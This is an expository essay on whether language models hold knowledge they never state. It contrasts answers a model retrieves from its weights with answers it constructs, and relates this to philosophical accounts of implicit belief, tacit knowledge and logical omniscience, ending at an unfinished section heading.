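# Whether a language model knows things it never states: retrieved and constructed answers

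## What retrieving and constructing an answer mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers set its internal numbers by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. Many of the finished model's answers to questions repeat something those documents stated, but others seem to have no such source. Hardly anyone has written that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox, yet a model will answer yes when asked whether it is. Does an answer that a model works out differ in kind from one that it learned? And can a model know something that it has never put into words, or never would? Both questions depend on how a model produces its answers.

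### From a question to an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace how a language model processes the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", from the chat window to the reply. Software first joins the question to any standing instructions and earlier conversation, then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model replaces each token's index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token. Each layer of the network then combines its inputs using weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes a new list for each token, called a hidden state, to the layer above. Some parts of a layer move information between token positions, so the hidden state at the final question mark can carry information about Darwin's book.

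After the last layer the network outputs a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with score $u_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 1, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At a temperature of 0.1 the leading word, "all", rises to 0.95.

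A forward pass is one run of the network from input to probabilities, and it yields one token. The software usually picks that token by sampling, or drawing at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again. This loop produces "Charles", then "Darwin", and stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

No step in this loop opens a document. During pretraining, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it gives to the word that came next in the text. Developers then train the model on instructions with good responses, on human preferences between responses, and on problems with checkable answers. The model keeps only the effect of all this text on its weights. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and learned from over 15 trillion tokens, or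 about 37 tokens for each weight. That is far too much text for the weights to hold verbatim, although models can reproduce some passages word for word.

Most current models also write text, called thinking, before their final answer, because they were prompted or trained to do so. Each thinking token takes another forward pass and becomes part of the input to the next one, so the model can use results it wrote down earlier. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain that this matters for long problems because a single pass has a fixed number of layers and can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps, while a written chain can grow as long as the problem requires.

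### Why "looked up or computed" is the wrong contrast

A language model computes every answer it gives. It produces "Paris" as the capital of France through the same layers, and by the same multiplications and additions, as the digits of 17 times 24. Any useful distinction between retrieving and constructing an answer therefore has to concern what information the computation uses.

Retrieval, then, is producing an answer by drawing out an association that the model learned from training text that stated it. Construction is producing an answer by combining other learned facts or procedures, with no need for any training text to have stated it. (Engineers also use "retrieval" for systems that fetch documents from a search engine and paste them into the prompt. That is a separate matter: the retrieval at issue here is from the weights.)

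The second definition includes the words "no need" because training collections are so large that some page may well state almost any answer. Even if such a page exists, an answer counts as constructed if the model would have reached it without the page. Construction nearly always involves retrieval, because the facts that a model combines have to come from somewhere.

Nwadike and colleagues use different categories. They define memorization as near word-for-word reproduction that typically succeeds only when the wording has changed very little, and comprehension as learned association that still works under paraphrase. They use "reasoning" only for a search through intermediate steps, where both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has come before. Retrieval as defined above includes their memorization and much of their comprehension. Construction is broader than their reasoning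 because combining two facts in a fixed order counts as construction.

### Three ways of drawing the line

Some researchers examine the training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much individual training documents raised the probability of a model's answer. If a model retrieves an answer, they argued, a few specific documents containing it should contribute heavily and most others hardly at all. If it generalises, many documents should contribute a little each, and much the same documents should matter for every question that calls for the same procedure. Outsiders generally can't search the training text of a leading company's models. Several of this team worked at Cohere, which built the models in the study, but even they could score only a sample of 5 million documents. An answer missing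 from the sample may still be in the rest of the training text.

Other researchers look for the intermediate steps inside the model. If a model constructs an answer from two facts, the intermediate fact should appear in the network's internal activity during the forward pass, and replacing it with a different one should change the answer accordingly. This is the most direct approach, but it requires access to the weights and a reliable way to interpret the internal activity.

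The third approach requires only the ability to ask the model questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it for mathematics problems. If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that has memorised the old answer should tend to repeat it, while a model that works out the answer should change its response. If rewording leaves the meaning unchanged, the model that works out the answer should still be right, but the one that memorised it may fail.

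Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, also rely on behaviour alone, but they classify facts instead of questions. They test whether a model can complete a fact in something like its original context with thinking switched off. If the model fails but answers questions about the fact with thinking on, they label the case "inference without encoding". This is about as close as a behavioural test comes to identifying construction, but Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored the fact and the completion test missed it.

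The wording of a question complicates any test of this sort. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied what models do when a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact they have memorised, such as the capital of a country. Across 31 models, they found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift a model's reliance on the memorised fact by up to 80 percentage points. So when a model fails on a paraphrased question, the failure may be due more to the new wording than to how the model got its original answer.

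### Four questions

The question "What is the capital of France?" is about as pure a case of retrieval as there is. Countless documents state the answer, and training has linked "capital" and "France" to "Paris". A model could conceivably construct the answer by combining the location of the French parliament with the general rule that parliaments sit in capitals, but it doesn't need to. The question also shows a limit of the behavioural test. Changing "France" to "Peru" changes the answer to "Lima", as it would if the model worked answers out, but the model has only moved from one stored association to another. The test can distinguish retrieval from construction only when the edited question has no stored answer.

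A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could retrieve "Austin" if it had learned the answer from a quiz or puzzle that put the question in roughly this form. It could construct the answer by going from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced both a two-step route and a shortcut in the same answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. A model can therefore use both retrieval and construction to produce the same answer, even when that answer is a single word.

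Retrieval seems an unlikely way for a model to answer "Is Jakarta bigger than a breadbox?", but the model may have seen the question in training, because philosophers have used it as an example in writing about belief. A question about Surabaya and a toaster would be a better test because it is less likely to have appeared in the training text. To construct the answer, the model would combine the facts that Jakarta is a city many kilometres across and that a breadbox fits on a kitchen counter. In a person, philosophers would call the result an implicit belief, which follows quickly from stored beliefs without being stored itself. A correct "yes" is weak evidence that the model compared the two sizes, because a random guess would be right half the time and a simple association between cities and bigness would always produce the right answer to this question.

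**Which book by Toni Morrison has a title that starts with S?** This is a constrained question: its answer must meet several conditions that are unlikely to have been stored together. Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *KITAB*, assembled 12,989 questions of this type about 611 authors. Each one names an author and adds one or two conditions on the book, such as its first letter, the number of words in its title or its year of publication. They measure how demanding a question is by its constrainedness,

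$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{S}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $S$ the number that satisfy the condition. Morrison wrote eleven novels, two of which, *Sula* and *Song of Solomon*, start with S, so among the novels $\kappa$ is about 0.82. For the first-letter questions with no further condition in KITAB the average is 0.90, which means that only about one in ten of an author's books will do.

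Retrieval would require something like an alphabetical catalogue in the training text. Construction would mean recalling Morrison's titles, checking the first letter of each and discarding the ones that fail. The network receives index numbers for tokens, not their spelling, so to check the letter it must also have learned that "Sula" begins with S. Abdin and colleagues included a condition in which the model first lists all of the author's books and then filters the list, which makes the steps of the construction visible in the output.

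A good constrained question avoids conditions that the most obvious answer already satisfies. For example, a model asked for a Toni Morrison novel that starts with B may answer *Beloved*, probably her most famous book, based on the author's name alone.

### Three senses of "never states"

In the weakest sense, a fact is unstated if the model has not stated it so far. This is true of nearly everything for a newly trained model, which has not yet answered anyone. We can check it with a log of the model's outputs. The fact about Jakarta is unstated in this sense until somebody asks about it, which raises the philosophical question of whether the model already knew the answer just before then.

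In a stronger sense, a model does not state something in a great many samples. Repeated sampling is the evidence that bears on this, and the number of samples matters a great deal. If each sample has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, known as pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model gives the right answer once in a thousand tries on average, eight samples will miss it more than 99% of the time, and a thousand samples will still miss it about 37% of the time. Calderon and colleagues draw eight responses per question, which suits their purpose of testing whether a model is right more often than not. Eight responses would be a poor basis for claiming that the model never gives the right answer.

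Such a result also holds only for the conditions of the test. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that thinking brings out correct answers to simple one-fact questions that are otherwise effectively unreachable, so even a thousand failures with thinking off don't show what a model would do with it on. Because these questions have no steps to work through, the extra text seems to help retrieval, and a model that thinks before it answers is not necessarily constructing the answer.

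In its strongest sense, "never states" means that a model would not state something under any prompt, which is almost never literally true. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Jurafsky and Martin point out that random sampling could therefore produce any token, unless the software excludes unlikely ones. A prompt can also contain the sentence and ask the model to repeat it. A usable version of the claim has to exclude prompts that reveal the answer and ignore answers sampled by chance.

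A single successful prompt would refute the claim that no prompt can elicit a particular answer from a model, but failed prompts can't prove it, however many there are. Readings of hidden states address the related question of whether information about the answer is present inside the network but missing from its output. They can't show that no prompt would elicit the answer, and Calderon and colleagues suspect that some of what looks accessible only from the inside consists of stored facts that the right prompt could bring out. The best available support for the claim would be a convincing internal reading together with a long, unsuccessful search for such a prompt. Whoever runs that search also has to rule out refusal, because preference training teaches models to withhold some answers they could otherwise give.

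## Philosophical accounts of knowledge that was never put into words

Philosophers who ask what people know without having said it usually begin with belief, because most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is a true belief that the person has good reason to hold.

### How many beliefs about the planets?

Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, and so on without end. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is a problem for a common view of belief. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it, perhaps a sentence in an internal code, that is ready for use in reasoning and action. A person who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores that representation and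 can recall it when she sees a snail days later. But nobody can store a separate representation for every number greater than eight.

Philosophers distinguish an occurrent belief, which is at the front of someone's mind, from a dispositional belief, which the person holds the rest of the time. A man who finds plaid ties hideous still holds that belief when he is asleep. For a representationalist, the belief becomes occurrent when he retrieves the stored representation. The case of "fewer than 127 planets" is harder because he probably never stored a representation to retrieve.

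In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend the strictest answer, that people believe only what they have stored. They hold that experiments should decide whether a person has stored "there are fewer than 127 planets" or can merely infer it. Other things being equal, inference should take longer than activating a stored representation, so the person should be faster to confirm that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127.

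They add that other things often aren't equal, so retrieving an answer can take longer than constructing one. Someone may need more time to retrieve an old password than to judge whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush, even though she has surely never made that comparison before. We therefore can't tell from response time alone whether she retrieved an answer or constructed it.

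According to the storage answer, retrieval and construction differ in kind, and only retrieved answers express what a person already believed. She doesn't believe the conclusion of an inference until she draws it. This means people lack many beliefs that we would ordinarily credit them with. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this consequence because they trust the psychology of belief more than everyday ways of talking about it.

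Daniel Dennett's answer keeps more of the everyday verdicts. He once remarked to an audience that it should be no news to them that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although the thought had probably never occurred to them. On his proposal, a person implicitly believes whatever she could swiftly derive from what she explicitly believes. A finite memory can then support infinitely many beliefs. (Social psychologists use "implicit belief" differently, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, for attitudes that conflict with the ones a person consciously endorses.)

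Hartry Field and William Lycan pointed out that swiftness is a matter of degree. A person who believes that there are eight planets can tell at once that there are fewer than 127. She may need a second or two to confirm that there are fewer than the fifth prime number, which is 11, and perhaps half a minute to confirm that there are fewer than the cube root of 700, which is about 8.9. All three conclusions follow from the same stored fact and some arithmetic. Dennett's proposal doesn't specify how quickly she must reach a conclusion to count as already believing it, rather than merely being able to work it out.

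The boundary between implicit beliefs and consequences that the person doesn't believe is vague, though the clear cases remain clear. This vagueness limits what we can conclude from the proposal about a difference in kind, although the boundary between stored and derived beliefs may still be sharp.

The line between stored and derived beliefs depends on how the mind stores things. Some philosophers think that mental representations are more like maps than sentences. If someone moves a mountain on a map, its distance from every other place changes at once, with no further inference. A mental map of the solar system could likewise represent at once that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10 and fewer than 11. If this is right, the planets case involves no derivation, only different ways of reading one representation. One difficulty for this view is that it is hard to draw a map that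 represents "some lakes east of the mountain" without specifying how many lakes there are and where.

### A sum that nobody has done before

Robert Audi drew a further distinction in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. Someone with a dispositional belief already has the belief and only needs to retrieve it. Someone with a disposition to believe hasn't formed the belief, but would in the right circumstances. A man talking excitedly in a restaurant may be disposed to believe that he is speaking too loudly, because he would believe it as soon as he noticed. It doesn't follow that he believed it all along. Audi compared dispositional beliefs to text in a computer's memory but not on its screen, and dispositions to believe to results that the computer could display only after a calculation.

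An adult who has never added 4,387 and 2,945 can do it in a few seconds by adding the columns and carrying, which gives 7,332. Before she does the sum, she is disposed to believe that the total is 7,332, but she has no such belief to retrieve. If someone asks her for the total an hour later, she may give the same answer by retrieving it from memory rather than constructing it again.

Her response to a false statement helps to show what changed. Before she did the sum, she could have heard that the total was 7,322 without surprise. Afterwards she would object. She would object at once to the statement that there are 200 planets, even if she had never thought about that number. Audi's distinction, strictly applied, groups the sum with "fewer than 200 planets" before she does the sum, since she has formed neither belief. But she reacts differently to false statements about them, because she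 is ready to rely on the fact about the planets and not on the total.

Dispositionalists think that belief consists in such reactions. On the traditional version of their view, to believe something is to be disposed to agree with it, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to rely on it when making plans. Suppose an alien becomes a tax lawyer in the United States and behaves in every way like his colleagues. It seems natural to say that he believes American tax returns are normally due on April 15, even if we know nothing about what goes on in his head. For a dispositionalist, whether a person believes something does not depend on whether these dispositions come from a stored sentence or a quick inference.

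This view also has to account for beliefs that people would never express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. If only outward behaviour counted, it would be hard to say what makes this a belief. Most later dispositionalists therefore count private reactions, such as silent disapproval and inner speech, as part of what makes up a belief.

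Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions describe what a believer does without explaining it. They cite an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. The difference makes sense if people use a representation of the instructions that contains negations, because negation takes extra work. A dispositionalist can report the difference but needs something further to explain it. The result supports the idea that the form in which a person holds information matters. It doesn't show that all beliefs have a stored form, because the sorters had just heard their instructions.

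### The chess program that brings its queen out early

In Dennett's best-known example of unspoken belief, the designer of a chess program told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement that the queen should come out early.

The chess program is a harder case than the planets example because it contains no explicit statement from which the advice would quickly follow. Dennett thinks it is legitimate to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so captures patterns in its behaviour that would otherwise be very hard to predict. He accepts that a sophisticated enough chess machine could have beliefs in this sense.

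In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked where the chess program's information about the queen could be. He set aside the possibility that the program builds the goal "deploy the queen" while it is running, for example by following a rule to deploy its highest-rated piece, because the belief would then be explicit. The tendency to bring the queen out too soon could instead come from the order in which the program does things. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. If its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. The tendency could also depend on the opponents. The program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good players counter in a way that leaves the queen as the only defence for its knights.

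Cummins then considered a program that does contain an instruction to deploy the queen early. He argued that even this program doesn't believe it should do so, because it executes the instruction without representing it. A rubber band behaves according to the rule "if pulled, stretch", but nobody thinks it knows that rule. The program does represent the position of the pieces, and it uses that representation to choose a move. For Cummins, a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence.

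He made a similar point about people who repair appliances. A novice remembers that appliances don't start when they are unplugged and infers that she should check the plug. An expert just checks it. If the expert's rule has become pure procedure, Cummins would say that it has ceased to be knowledge, however well it works. (Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge is less demanding, since it requires only an internal causal structure that guides behaviour as the rule would.)

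Someone working out the sum can carry digits correctly without being able to state the rule for carrying, so by Cummins's standard she may not know the rule. But she can use the total as a premise, check it, and give it up if she finds an error. She can therefore know a constructed answer even if she doesn't know the method that produced it.

### Knowing while seeming to guess

The planets case suggests that people believe things they have never stored. Colin Radford described something like the reverse in a 1966 paper, *Knowledge—By Examples*. Jean, a French Canadian who says he knows no English history, takes a quiz on it. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets several dates right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. He learned the dates at school and has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knew when Elizabeth died, although Jean was not sure of the date and did not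 believe it.

If Radford is right, knowledge doesn't require belief, and the traditional analysis is wrong. David Armstrong defended the analysis by arguing that Jean does believe the answer but is unaware that he does. Others could reply that Jean doesn't know it, because he has no reason, from his own point of view, to prefer 1603 to 1605. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) gave members of the public a similar case, and found them much more willing to say that an unconfident examinee knows the answer than that she believes it. The result is evidence about how people use the two words, and it counts against treating the traditional analysis as obvious.

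Without his time at school, Jean's answer of "1603" would be a lucky guess, even if he gave it with the same lack of confidence. Psychologists can detect information left over from earlier learning in the laboratory. They ask someone to memorise pairs of words, such as "stove" and "desk", and test her again two weeks later. She may remember almost none of the pairs and still relearn them more easily than she learned them the first time, because she has retained some information that she can't produce on request.

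Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish failures of access from failures of storage. A driver might read in an email that a bridge is closed, but set off towards it anyway and remember only when she sees it. She had stored the information all along but failed to access it. Access also comes in degrees. A person may recognise a name that she can't recall, or need a particular cue to recall it. So a wrong answer, or no answer, is weak evidence that someone never learned a fact.

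### If knowledge included every consequence

The problem of derived knowledge is most extreme in logic. In the standard formal model of knowledge, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that her information leaves open. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. If she hasn't looked outside, for instance, it is raining in some of the worlds left open and dry in others, so she doesn't know whether it is raining.

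Writing $K\varphi$ for "she knows $\varphi$", Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, set out what follows:

$$(K\varphi \wedge K(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \Rightarrow K\psi$$

In the possible-worlds model of knowledge, a person who knows $\varphi$ and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ also knows $\psi$. If both statements are true in all the worlds she considers possible, then $\psi$ is true in all of them too. She also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every world. If she knows the axioms of a mathematical theory, she knows every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

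No real person knows every consequence of what they know. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, or the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker added that a model in which people do know every consequence leaves out thinking over facts one already has. It also leaves out constructing answers, since such a person would have nothing left to work out.

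Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, responded by distinguishing two notions of belief. Explicit beliefs are those a person actually holds. Implicit beliefs are everything that would have to be true if the explicit ones were, however long it would take to work out. This sense of "implicit" is much wider than Dennett's because it doesn't require speed. Logical omniscience is then harmless, because it applies only to implicit beliefs.

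For explicit beliefs, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which can leave a question open or support both a statement and its denial. In an inconsistent situation, $\varphi$ and "$\varphi$ implies $\psi$" can both hold while $\psi$ does not, so someone can explicitly believe the first two without the third. Some consequences remain automatic, however. Anyone who explicitly believes "A and B" also explicitly believes A. The logic therefore separates explicit from implicit belief sharply, but it does so by logical form, without considering what a particular person can work out.

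Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, made the person's own abilities part of the definition. They divide her state at any moment into her data $\ell$, which is the information she has, and her algorithm $A$, which is the procedure she uses to answer questions. Given a statement and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". She has algorithmic knowledge of the statement, written $X\varphi$, under this condition:

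$$X\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A(\varphi, \ell) = \text{“Yes”}$$

If the algorithm returns "No", the agent doesn't know $\varphi$, and if it returns "?", she can't compute whether she does. A novice and an expert at blackjack may see the same cards and still know different things, because they apply different algorithms to what they see. The definition doesn't make anyone omniscient, because an algorithm need not return "Yes" for every consequence of the statements for which it already returns "Yes".

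The definition needs a safeguard, since a person whose algorithm always returned "Yes" would otherwise count as knowing everything. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when the person's information guarantees the statement. They acknowledge that without soundness, the definition describes something closer to belief.

Algorithmic knowledge does not distinguish retrieval from construction. An algorithm could reach "Yes" by finding the statement in a list or by a long deduction, and the result would be the same. Any difference in kind would have to lie in how the algorithm works. Halpern and colleagues also note that the division between data and algorithm is partly a matter of choice. For example, a cryptographic key can count as data or as part of the procedure for decrypting messages.

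### Multiplying two primes and factoring the product

Aaronson takes an example from Stalnaker that shows how much the form of a question matters. If the question is whether 43 × 37 equals 1,591, many people can work it out in their heads by treating the product as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), which is 1,600 − 9. If the question is what the prime factors of 1,591 are, the obvious method is to try the primes in order, and the first eleven, from 2 to 31, all fail before 37 succeeds. The true answers to the two questions state the same mathematical fact, yet a person may be able to give one quickly and not the other.

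The gap grows with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in school takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. Recovering the primes from their product by trying every number in turn could take around $10^{300}$ divisions. Mathematicians have much better methods of factoring, but none of them would factor a number this large in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

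On the standard model, someone who has only the product of two primes knows its factors, because the factorisation is true in every possible world. More oddly, she also has algorithmic knowledge of the statement that these two primes multiply to that number, because she can check it by multiplying them if someone shows them to her. Yet she could never have come up with the statement by herself.

Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is like knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, which means being able to answer an unlimited range of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, knowing that 43 × 37 is 1,591 means having a fast method of multiplying, and knowing the factors of 1,591 means having a fast method of factoring. A person can have the first method without the second. There may be no fast method of factoring, so her failure to find the factors of a large number need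 not be a failure of reasoning.

This offers a clearer basis for a difference in kind than response time did. There are about $10^{600}$ pairs of 300-digit numbers, far too many for any memory to store all their products. Anyone who can correctly multiply whichever pair we choose must be constructing the answer, using a method that, unlike a store of answers, doesn't have to grow with the number of possible questions. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to conversation. In principle, a finite table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, but the table would grow exponentially with that length and would soon be too big for the observable universe.

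The argument is much weaker for small problems, because there are only 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and a computer could easily store all their sums. The argument also doesn't rule out retrieval on a particular occasion, since someone who multiplies by a general method may still remember a few products.

Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal. First, it moves the problem from knowledge of facts to knowledge of methods, without making clear how someone learns a new method. Second, a single question belongs to many families. The question of whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) belongs to a hard family about large numbers in general and an easy one about numbers that end in 0, and a person knows the answer only if she notices the 0. Third, statements about unlimited families don't strictly apply to a fixed problem. Perfect play on an ordinary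 chessboard would take something like $10^{60}$ steps, which is a fixed number, so the theory alone doesn't explain why people who know the rules can't play perfectly. He concludes that complexity theory has not solved the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions can grow without bound.

### Is remembering itself a kind of construction?

Nearly all of these accounts treat retrieval as the simple part, in which a person gets back something they stored earlier. Philosophers and psychologists who study memory disagree about whether remembering works this way.

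C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the classic causal theory of memory in their 1966 paper *Remembering*. They argued that to remember an event, a person must have experienced it and must now represent it accurately enough. The experience must also have left a trace in her that helps to produce the present representation. In one of their examples, a painter paints a scene he thinks is imaginary, and his parents recognise it as a place he saw as a child. Martin and Deutscher say that he is remembering the place, even though he believes he made it up and, like Jean with his dates, does not know where it came from.

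In another example, a man loses all memory of a car accident. A hypnotist who has never heard of the accident later plants a story in his mind that happens to match it in every detail. The man's account is accurate, and he is convinced that he remembers the accident, but the theory implies that he doesn't. For Martin and Deutscher, remembering differs in kind from other ways of arriving at the same answer because of its causal history. Someone who works out that 4,387 and 2,945 make 7,332, forgets all about it and works it out again a year later has not remembered the total, even if she feels sure that she has.

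Frederic Bartlett's experiments had already raised doubts about how much a memory trace preserves. In *Remembering* (1932), he asked English readers to reproduce a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after intervals ranging from minutes to years. They shortened the story, left out the parts that puzzled them and changed unfamiliar details into familiar ones, such as canoes into boats. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild the past from a few surviving details and their general expectations, which he called schemas. If so, retrieval and construction differ largely in degree, since ordinary remembering involves both.

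His results are still compatible with the causal theory. The readers' versions were recognisable as the story they had read, so something from that first reading still affected them. Martin and Deutscher can accept a good deal of rebuilding as long as a trace contributes to it.

Kourken Michaelian went further in *Mental Time Travel* (2016). He argued that to remember an event is to imagine it using a reliable system for representing one's own past. The system usually draws on traces of the event, but it could in principle construct an accurate memory from other experiences and general knowledge alone, and this would still count as remembering. On this view, remembering a past event and imagining a future one do not differ in kind.

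Michaelian's theory concerns memory of events in a person's own life, and it is harder to apply to isolated facts. Someone remembering a birthday party could fill in many parts of it from other parties, but the year of Elizabeth I's death has very few parts to fill in. A person who knows that Shakespeare wrote for both Elizabeth and her successor could work out that Elizabeth died around 1600, but would need to have learned something more specific to get to 1603.

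## Whether those accounts let a language model know what it does not say

Philosophers developed most of these accounts with people in mind, but Martin Davies developed his account of tacit knowledge in 1990 to ask whether neural networks could know rules that nobody had written into them. He concluded that they could not. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can. If she is right, a model could have this kind of knowledge without ever stating it.

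### Between a database and a coincidence

Budding begins with a strong and a weak sense of knowing a rule. A program with a database that contains "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. When someone asks for the capital, the program looks up that entry, so the entry explains the answer. A neural network has no such entries, and its weights don't correspond one by one to facts or rules.

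In the weak sense, a system knows a rule if its behaviour conforms to it. Suppose a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, and fit equally well the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. We can't tell from conformity alone which rule the network uses, or whether it uses either. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, since several sets of grammatical rules might fit what people say equally well.

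Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between explicit knowledge of it and conformity to it. The rule isn't written anywhere in the system, but an internal structure produces the behaviour the rule describes. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding explains using an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The condition of semantic description is that the network's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower clearly do.

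The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires a single mechanism to produce the answers to all inputs that share a pattern of meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same part of the network. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers by separate routes. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by changing something inside them. A change to the shared mechanism should alter every answer about the tower, while a change to one memorised route should alter only one. Davies also answers Quine's problem this way, because two systems that behave alike can respond differently to such changes.

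The condition of syntactic structure requires all inputs about the Eiffel Tower to share some property inside the network, such as a pattern of activity, that engages the right mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of a representation, not to grammar.

### "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee"

Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. In the networks he had in mind, the activity that represents coffee depends on context, so it differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two phrases have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism. The network then fails the condition of causal systematicity as well.

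Budding replies by weakening the condition to require only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. Language models meet this condition, since words with related meanings have embeddings that lie close together. She argues that this leads a model to process similar inputs in similar ways. Her evidence comes from experiments that edit facts in a model's weights. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it also said that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. She calls this evidence preliminary because the edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or altered unrelated facts.

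Closeness between representations seems too weak to do what Davies wanted. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous European landmarks, so their representations are probably fairly close, yet the network must map them to different answers. The argument therefore depends mostly on the editing experiments.

On the other hand, transformers may need less of a concession than Budding makes. The token for "coffee" starts with the same embedding in both phrases, and only later layers mix in the context. Two descriptions with no words in common are a harder case. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss an example from Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that became active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge, when a text described it without naming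 it, and when the model received a picture of it. This feature is close to the shared property that Davies demanded, although it appears partway through the network and not at its input.

The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. It answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

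### Is this too thin to be knowledge?

A structure could meet Davies's conditions and still not be what most people mean by knowledge. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France needs some idea of what a capital is, whereas a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without the concepts needed to state it. People can also use their beliefs for almost any purpose, but they use their tacit grasp of grammar for little except forming and understanding sentences. Budding acknowledges these worries but sets them aside because she wants to explain how models behave.

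The worries apply more to grammar than to facts about landmarks. Whatever leads a model to say "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can also contribute to its answers about walking routes, hotels and French history. Beckmann and Queloz add that a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge serves partly as a concept, because it connects many different descriptions of the same thing. On their account, a model stores a fact as a learned connection between features. In an idealised network, one large weight might connect "Golden Gate Bridge" to "in San Francisco", so that activating the first feature activates the second. Real models spread each feature across many neurons, but the principle is the same.

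This still doesn't meet Cummins's condition that a belief must be open to revision in light of evidence. New evidence from a user can change a model's answers for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Finding tacit knowledge in a model would still be useful, even if it is not knowledge in the full sense, because it would show that a single structure underlies a large family of possible answers, including many the model has never given.

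### Which prompts count?

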